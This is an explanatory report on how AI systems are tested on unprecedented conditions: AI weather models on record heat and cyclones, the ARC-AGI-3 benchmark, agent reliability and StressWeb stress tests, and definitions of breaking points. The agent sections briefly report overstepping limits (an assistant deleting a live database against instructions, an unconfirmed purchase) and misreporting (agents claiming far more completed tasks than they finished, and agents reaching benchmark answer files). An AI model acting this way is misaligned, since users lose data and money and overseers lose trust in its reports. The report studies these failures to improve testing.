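WeatherNext 2, a Google model, scored better overall on heat than the physics-based ensemble, but this doesn't show that it is better at forecasting unprecedented heatwaves. Only 28 cases went beyond depth 2, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, the WeatherNext 2 ensemble's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Its better overall score came from the many cases in which no such record fell. The physics-based ensemble had predicted extreme heat of this kind about eight times as often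 as it occurred, and these false alarms made its score much worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is a different skill from forecasting an unprecedented heatwave. The cold results are better evidence of that skill, because on the 203 cases beyond depth 2, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for AI on record heat in the same year. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, the physics-based ensemble was still too cool 12 hours before the peak, while the AI ensembles gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

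Part of this gap came from errors that are easy to correct. When the researchers corrected the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical formula fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, it missed only 9 to 16% of records, about the same as WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms. At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken, while the corrected ensemble scored 14% better.

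### Which records were broken?

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the time each forecast started. Measured against the same historical limits, ERA5 had 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Many of the cases that appeared in only one were close to each other in place or time.

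The choice of reference data affects which model scores better. The AI models that Wessel and colleagues tested had received extra training on the operational analysis, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against it. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations, whose readings neither AI model had directly trained on, the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one, but they still missed 50 to 52% of records entirely, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. When van Velthoven and colleagues switched from ERA5 to the operational analysis, three of their four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the heat record, although most regained it at greater depths.

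Results also depend on how testers select and score events. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three single-forecast AI models with HRES on records from 2022. HRES tended to do best on measures that counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on measures that also counted false alarms. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study of records, co-wrote the paper. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted single forecasts into probabilities using the same method for every model, and found that GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

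Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, but they described the evidence as narrow. Their formal review left out preprints, including the two ensemble studies. Those studies weaken the case that AI models generally fail on record heat and cold, but they leave more doubt about wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever dataset they used as the truth.

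None of this establishes that the AI models can extrapolate. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in southern Spain, so a globally trained model may succeed by translocation, which means applying what it learned in one region to another. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to remove examples of comparable heat in every region from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones.

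Waiting also becomes harder as developers train on more recent years. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of AI and physics-based models supported by the World Meteorological Organization. The comparison uses only forecasts for 2024, because many AI models were trained on data up to 2022 and then trained further on later years. A longer test period would have included more extremes, but some of them might already have been in the training data.

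### New storms, but not unprecedented ones

A storm that happened after training is new to the model, but it may resemble many storms in the training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Each storm came after the training years of the models tested on it. But the storms ranged from Category 1 to 5, and the study doesn't show that any lay outside the range of the training data.

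The AI models were better at predicting where the storms would go. The researchers tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the 2025 storms. For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to score, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based ensemble did. It also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

At short and intermediate range, FGN and GenCast usually predicted peak cyclone winds that were too weak. Their ensembles also often had too little spread, so the true wind fell outside the predicted range too often. A possible cause, simpler than a failure to extrapolate, is that both models had trained on ERA5, which underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Further training on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

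The models did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. So a model can predict storms that are too weak but whose wind and pressure are still realistically related. Chalumeau and colleagues chose only cyclones that actually formed, so their test can't measure false alarms.

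*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists an inability to forecast gray swans among the known failures of AI weather models. The 178 cyclones are not strong evidence against that claim, because a model can forecast new but familiar storms well and unprecedented ones poorly.

### Constructing a storm

Testers can construct an extreme event instead of waiting for one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from real weather and search for small changes that would have turned an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in September 2022. They looked for changes that would have made it turn west and strike the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

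The method needs a weather model through which a computer can trace how each change in the starting conditions affects the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with corrections learned from ERA5. They minimised a quantity with three parts:

J = (z − g)² + α × (size of the changes) + β × (jump in the first hour)

Here z measures the forecast pressure near where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target value. The second part keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and the third discourages changes that would make the simulated atmosphere shift abruptly at the start. The program runs a two-day forecast, calculates which changes to the starting weather would lower J, makes a small adjustment and repeats this 1,000 times.

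In the unaltered forecast, Fiona reached Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (hPa). In the altered one, it turned sharply west and deepened to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which shifted a trough of low pressure in the upper air so that it merged with the hurricane. The method produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes.

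The constructed storm shows what might be possible, but not how likely it is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 sets of random changes of about the same size, none produced anything close to it. The trough was also unusually cold, reaching −22°C, while the record low at that height over Wallops Island, Virginia, for the same date and hour is −21°C.

The storm's severity depends partly on α, which the user chooses. Multiplying α by five raised the central pressure to 940 hPa, about the same as Sandy's, and setting it to zero lowered the pressure to 896 hPa, so 919 hPa is not an estimate of the worst possible storm. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Its unaltered forecast made Fiona far weaker than the real storm, whose central pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa. When the researchers ran the altered starting weather on a finer grid, the pressure was 929 hPa.

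Someone could test an AI forecaster on this storm by giving it the altered starting weather and comparing its forecast with NeuralGCM's. But NeuralGCM is partly learned from past weather, so a disagreement wouldn't show which model was wrong. A fully physics-based model run from the same starting weather would provide a more independent comparison, though still a simulated one.

Withholding real extremes from a model's training data can help check the extremes it generates. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates possible continuations of a rainstorm over southeast Texas from its first hours. They removed 96 of the most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data, then generated 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the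 continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity. The share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

This need not contradict FourCastNet's failure, because StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm, while a forecasting model has to predict whether a storm will become extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet. Starting from one hour of Harvey's rain, its median continuation produced 268 mm over two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues say that the storms' frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

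### Can anyone certify that a test is new?

Weather researchers can check what a model has seen, because ERA5 is public and contains measurable quantities. They can look up the highest temperature in the training years and see whether a new reading exceeds it. A large general-purpose model's training data may include much of the public internet along with private material. Developers seldom publish it in full, so outsiders can't search it for a test question or a close copy. Even with full access, they would have to decide how closely a problem can resemble one in the training data and still count as new. A problem with new wording may still need only a familiar method, much as Dubai's storm resembled storms elsewhere.

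The same three substitutes are available, but they work less well. Only a large model's developer could withhold a kind of problem, because that requires training the model again. Testers can wait for problems written after the training data ends, but these are no longer new once the next model trains on them. Most testers therefore have to construct new problems and keep them secret.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an attempt to do this with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for verified scores. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, but that the best score by a leading AI model when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

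Scores have since risen. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that presents the games to a model and carries out its moves. The same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model keeps from earlier moves. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. The harness accounted for the 37-point difference, so a low score on a new test doesn't necessarily show that the model itself lacks the ability.

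We can't tell from the scores alone why they have risen since March. The later models may be better at working out unfamiliar rules. But once the format was public, any developer could also build similar games and train on them without seeing the hidden ones. The hidden games would then differ from the training games only in their details. We would need the developers' training records to know which explanation is right.

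Under either explanation, the test went from almost impossible to mostly solved in less than six months. A score on a task meant to be unprecedented is therefore most informative when the model finished training before the task's format became public. To repeat the March test on later models, ARC Prize would need a different kind of game, which would also start to become less novel as soon as it was announced.

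## How are AI agents tested when tools fail and instructions vary?

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as searching a database or booking a flight, and using software tools to perform them. Testers make those tools fail, change the format of the data the tools return, reword the instructions and run each task several times. In tests of 15 models, reworded instructions hurt performance more than failing tools did. In separate tests on websites, the most damaging change was requiring a double-click where agents expected a single click.

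### Why agents need their own tests

An AI agent may take dozens of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question can check its one answer before acting on it. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of succeeding and the agent can't correct its errors, it completes the whole task only about 60% of the time. This is one reason evaluators also measure agents by the length of the tasks they can finish.

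Some failures arise from how components interact, even when no component has obviously failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. They also list failures that single-question tests can't reveal, such as choosing the wrong tool or endlessly retrying a failed action.

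An agent's errors can also have effects outside the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In an average-case score, either error would count as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer.

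The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that runs varied even though they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever they could. One likely cause is that the load on a server can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can create tiny rounding differences that lead the agent to take a different action.

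### Faults, formats and wording

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve finding information on the web and in files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, then again under three kinds of perturbation.

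Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail during a test. Here, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals for too many requests 20% and network failures 15%. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.

The test was milder than the 20% suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees any error, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls that fail for good is therefore

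0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that made 20 calls would see a failure on about a third of its tasks, and only about one call in 500 would return incomplete, malformed or empty data. The paper's description instead has the agent doing the retrying, which would be a harder test.

For the environment changes, the researchers altered the format of data but not its meaning. On τ-bench, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the reply came inside an extra layer of structure. An agent that understands the reply should still find the right flight. On GAIA, the researchers also changed the question, for example by putting it in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you".

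For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. Rewording an instruction can also change the task's difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

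### Repeated attempts

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. Its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It gives 0.64 at 90% success and also at 10%, so a high score can belong to an agent that almost never works.

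Five runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is. If its true chance of success is 90%, the expected score from five runs is about 0.71, because all five often succeed by luck. For an agent with a 50% chance, the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

A measure called pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used with τ-bench in 2024, takes success into account as well. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

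pass^k = pᵏ

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, or pᵏ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. An agent that handles a request correctly 90% of the time would get eight identical requests all right only 43% of the time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an agent that succeeds half the time, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@k is useful if someone can pick out the correct attempt, and pass^k is useful if every attempt takes effect.

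Testers calculate pass^k for each task, then average the results across the benchmark. Raising the average accuracy to the power k gives the wrong answer when some tasks are harder than others, as these hypothetical agents show.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 90% | 1.00 | 90% |
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
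| Has a 10% chance on every task | 10% | 0.64 | Almost 0% |

A single benchmark run would give about the same score to an agent that always fails the same tasks and one that may fail on any task. A company could avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those tasks, but it couldn't avoid the second agent's failures this way. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

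Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents take similar steps each time. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order, using the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches, reads and books on one run, but reads, searches and books on the next, the mix of actions is identical, but two of the three positions differ, so the order score is only 0.33. A third metric measures how much time and money vary between runs. Agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order, and the time and money they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

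### Measuring robustness, predictability and safety

The robustness score for each kind of perturbation is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = accuracy under perturbation / baseline accuracy

An agent whose task completion rate falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95, while one whose rate falls from 90% to 81% scores only 0.90, even though it still completes more than twice as many tasks.

Predictability concerns an agent's confidence in its own work. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to have succeeded. Calibration measures whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the failures. The Brier score combines the two:

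Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of cases in which the agent broke none of the stated rules, such as checking a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the cases with a violation, and equals 1 minus their average severity, which counts 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. GPT-4o judged both. The overall safety score is

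1 − (share of cases with a violation × average severity)

The safety score can look reassuring even when violations are fairly common. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety, although it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6.

Four of the twelve metrics measure consistency, three measure robustness, three measure predictability and two measure safety. Rabanser and colleagues average the consistency, robustness and predictability scores into one reliability score, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because a rare but catastrophic failure would barely change the average.

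### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved, while discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

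Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, gives the same 15 models' scores, averaged over the benchmarks. The mean robustness score was 0.97 for faults, 0.95 for environment changes and 0.86 for reworded instructions. Thirteen of the 15 models scored lowest on rewording. Even the model with the highest overall reliability lost 16% of its accuracy when the wording changed.

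Rewording the instructions did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, so it may still choose the right one after a slight misreading. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table compares OpenAI's models on τ-bench, using Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

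| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. A weak agent can get a fairly high reliability score by failing consistently. The least accurate model on the dashboard completed 16.7% of its tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest was 0.87. Because the range is so narrow, reliability would look slow to improve even if it rose steadily with accuracy. More accurate models were usually more reliable, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 across the 15 models.

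The reliability score isn't fully separate from accuracy either. Nearly two thirds of GPT-5.5's gain came from predictability. An agent that knew nothing about individual tasks and always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would get a Brier score of 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 did worse than this baseline, and GPT-5.5 only matched it.

The lack of progress in consistency on GAIA is stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

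Small differences on τ-bench mean little with only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 0.919 for environment changes corresponds to losing fewer than two tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another scaffold might give different results. They also used a language model to judge safety, which adds errors.

Faults in the test environment can also distort agents' scores. While checking the GAIA scaffold, the Princeton team found that agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to online copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. The team fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

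### StressWeb

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites. The researchers built ten working sites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted each task on the unaltered site and under six perturbations, with a limit of 100 steps. A program checked whether the agent had reached checkpoints such as opening the right page or filling in a required form.

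The table shows the percentage of checkpoints passed, as an average for all eight models and for two of them.

| Setting | All eight | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered site | 53.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page's code | 49.8 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Clicks and text entries fail at random | 46.1 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 45.8 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
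| Pop-up windows | 43.0 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Double-click needed, with instructions on the page | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Double-click needed, without instructions | 26.2 | 23.4 | 28.9 |

The paper's text gives an average of 54.3% for the unaltered sites, but its detailed results average 53.9%. All eight models did worse under every perturbation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on unaltered sites, but Claude was ten points ahead when the page explained the double-click.

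On the sites that required a double-click without saying so, a single click only selected an item. The agents often failed to learn from this. About 96% of their runs included the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on unaltered sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. The average run grew from 62 steps to 91, so the limit of 100 steps probably cut some attempts short. Agents also claimed to have completed far more tasks than they had, 5.3 times as many in the worst case.

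Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every setting, usually in seven to ten steps, so the perturbed tasks were still possible, at least for people who use computers a lot. The models date from 2025, so the results don't show how newer ones would perform. Each model had 1,043 evaluations, which implies only one run for each task and setting, so small differences for a single model may be chance.

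### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

The StressWeb agents lost about 14% of their unaltered score when actions failed, while the Princeton agents lost only about 3% of their accuracy when faults were introduced. The difference in how harsh the tests were could explain much of this gap. In StressWeb, 35% of actions could fail, and an agent had to notice that nothing had happened. In the Princeton test, if the pseudocode is accurate, about 2% of calls failed permanently, mostly with an explicit error. A near-perfect fault score therefore shows only that agents can handle occasional, clearly reported errors.

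The simulated faults in these tests may not follow the same patterns as real ones. The Princeton software makes calls fail at random, and each retry is more likely to succeed than the last. During a real outage, every call may fail for an hour, however often the agent retries. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they left out database reorganisations, new versions of a tool's interface and changed document layouts. Bai and colleagues applied their perturbations, which they call "controlled abstractions", one at a time, although a slow website may also have pop-ups.

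The available evidence answers only part of this objection. The students' perfect scores show that StressWeb's perturbations leave the tasks solvable, but not whether, or how often, real websites behave this way. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three real failures, including the deleted database and the unauthorised purchase. However, they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards, without running the tests on those systems, and none of the three failures began with a timeout or a malformed reply. The incidents therefore support testing safety and consistency more than they support testing with this particular set of faults.

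Neither study compares its injected faults with a log of real ones. A company that already runs an agent could make that comparison by recording every tool call, noting which ones failed and for how long, and what the agent did next. Testers could then replay the recorded outages and check whether the agents that do best with artificial faults also do best with real ones.

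## What counts as a breaking point?

A breaking point is the severity at which a system's performance first falls below a stated threshold. A test at one fixed strength, such as a 35% chance that a click fails, measures how much accuracy an agent loses under that condition, but not how much worse conditions could get before the agent stops being useful. The threshold can be a fixed accuracy or a fraction of the system's own baseline, and this choice can reverse how the same systems rank. Researchers also define breaking points for single inputs and for statistical estimates, but these measure different things.

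### Fixed and relative thresholds

Let a(s) be accuracy at severity s. With a fixed threshold t, the breaking point is

s* = the lowest s for which a(s) < t

With a relative threshold, testers choose a fraction q of baseline accuracy instead:

s* = the lowest s for which a(s) < q × a(0)

Suppose two hypothetical image classifiers have these accuracies, in per cent:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
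|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 93 | 90 | 84 | 70 | 45 |
| Model B | 80 | 79 | 78 | 76 | 72 | 66 |

If the threshold is 80% of baseline, A has to stay at or above 76% and B at or above 64%. A breaks at level 4 and B never does. If the threshold is a fixed 80%, A still breaks at level 4, but B breaks at level 1. A also has the higher mean over levels 1 to 5, 76.4% against 74.2%. Other thresholds give still other results:

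| Threshold | A breaks at | B breaks at |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 80% | Level 4 | Level 1 |
| Fixed 75% | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Fixed 70% | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| 90% of baseline | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| 80% of baseline | Level 4 | Never |

A relative threshold suits a researcher who wants to know how much a stress lowers each model's accuracy from its own baseline. It is a poor guide to which model to buy, because a low baseline makes the threshold easier to meet. B never breaks by this measure, yet it makes more errors than A at every level up to 3. A fixed threshold suits a buyer whose task requires a certain accuracy.

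Small differences can also decide where a model is counted as breaking. B misses the fixed 80% threshold at level 1 by one point. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the test can't establish that B broke there.

Guessing creates another problem for relative thresholds. On questions with four options, a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If its baseline is 30% and the threshold is 80% of baseline, or 24%, the model could lose all its ability without crossing the threshold. This floor is easy to overlook. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models that handle images and text to predict how their accuracy would fall as images got worse. Under blur, 23 of 25 open models predicted too large a drop, often to zero, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. For nearly every model,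 the average drop of the other models was a better predictor than the model's own forecast.

Researchers already use fixed thresholds for language models. *RULER* (2024) tests how well models handle long inputs and reports each model's "effective length", the longest input at which it still beats a reference score. For the question-answering tasks below, the reference is 48.6%, which Llama 2 7B, an early model, scored on inputs of 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three other early models.

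| Input length (thousands of tokens) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| LWM 7B | 42.7 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| Yarn 7B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 25.5 | 18.1 |

Mistral's effective length is 8,000 tokens, because it scored 0.2 points below the reference at 16,000. LWM, which has a claimed limit of a million tokens, scored below the reference even at 4,000. If the threshold is instead 80% of each model's own score at 4,000 tokens, Mistral breaks at 64,000 and LWM never breaks in the tested range. The choice of threshold reverses the order of these two real models, just as it does for A and B.

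### The smallest change that alters an answer

A degradation curve averages over many inputs. For a single input x, testers can ask how small a change δ is enough to alter the classifier's answer:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The change can take whatever form does the most damage, so this is a worst-case breaking point. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on r(x), because a smaller change might also have worked. Calculating r(x) exactly is too slow for large networks, but researchers can prove a lower limit, called a certified radius.

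Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by building a new classifier from an existing one. It adds random noise to an image many times, has the original classifier label every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies get that label and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

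can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function again, so a p of 97.7% gives a radius of 2σ.

The proof shows that a change of size d can, at worst, lower the share of copies with the original label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a percentage. Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 97.7%. A change of size 0.5 can then lower the share no further than 84.1%, but a change of size 1.0 can lower it to 50%, the point at which another label could win. The certified radius is therefore 1.0. The worst case occurs only when the classifier's boundary between labels is a flat surface at right angles to the change. Most real boundaries are more favourable, so the true breaking point is usually beyond the certified radius.

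Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 99.997% for p, which limits the certified radius to about 4σ. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the results instead.

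Using fewer samples makes the certificate more conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples and found that measured robustness to attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because measured robustness excluded inputs the system had already misclassified, while certified accuracy counted them as failures. The two metrics also used different measures of the size of a change.

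Certified radii for photographs are small compared with everyday degradation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, with the noise level adjusted for each radius. Stronger noise allowed larger radii but lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1% of the full range moves the image a distance of about 3.9, which is beyond all of these radii. That change would hardly affect most classifiers' predictions.

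A large certified radius can even be a fault, because some small changes should alter the answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier with certified answers for 87% of test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on the same scale. Within that limit, they altered images until people read a different digit. Because the classifier kept its original answers, as certified, it agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

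### The breakdown point in statistics

Statisticians have had a formal breaking point since 1968, when Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his doctoral thesis. It is the share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For a sample of n values,

breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest k for which changing k values can move the estimate without limit

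The mean of ten thermometer readings has a breakdown point of 1/10, because a single false reading can move it any distance if the reading is extreme enough. The median, or middle value, stays within the range of the genuine readings until about half of the ten are false.

The breakdown point varies the share of the data that is damaged and assumes the damage can be unlimited, whereas a degradation curve varies how badly the inputs are damaged. It suits a system that combines many readings, such as five thermometers of which two may fail in any way. In a recent example, *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proves that a method for averaging whole distributions has a breakdown point of about one half.

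Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, explain why the highest possible breakdown point is often one half. They consider estimates that move with the data, so that adding 5 to every reading adds 5 to the estimate. Suppose half the readings are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other half are the same values with a million added to each. Either half could be genuine and the other corrupted. An estimate near the first half is about a million away from the second, so no method of this kind can be safe in both cases.

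Without that restriction, a useless method has the highest breakdown point. An estimator that always returns zero never breaks down, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes. Davies and Gather give a less obvious example, a standard estimate capped at plus or minus n. It can't move without limit, so its breakdown point is 1, but bad data can still push it to the cap. Accuracy is always between 0 and 100%, so by the same definition no classifier would ever break down. Applying the idea to AI therefore requires replacing "without limit" with a threshold.

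Published values for the breaking point differ even for the median of three readings, which tolerates one false reading and fails with two. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) compares two definitions. One gives the largest fraction of false readings the median tolerates, 1/3, and the other gives the smallest fraction that makes it fail, 2/3.

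Hampel (2005) wrote in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that "different needs require different definitions". He had introduced the breakdown point to show how far he could trust a simple straight-line approximation of an estimate's errors. His rule of thumb was that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the approximation is therefore very accurate up to about 12% bad data and usable somewhat beyond 25%. No similar rule exists for neural networks, but an engineer would also want to know how a system behaves far below its breaking point.

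### The Collapse Point

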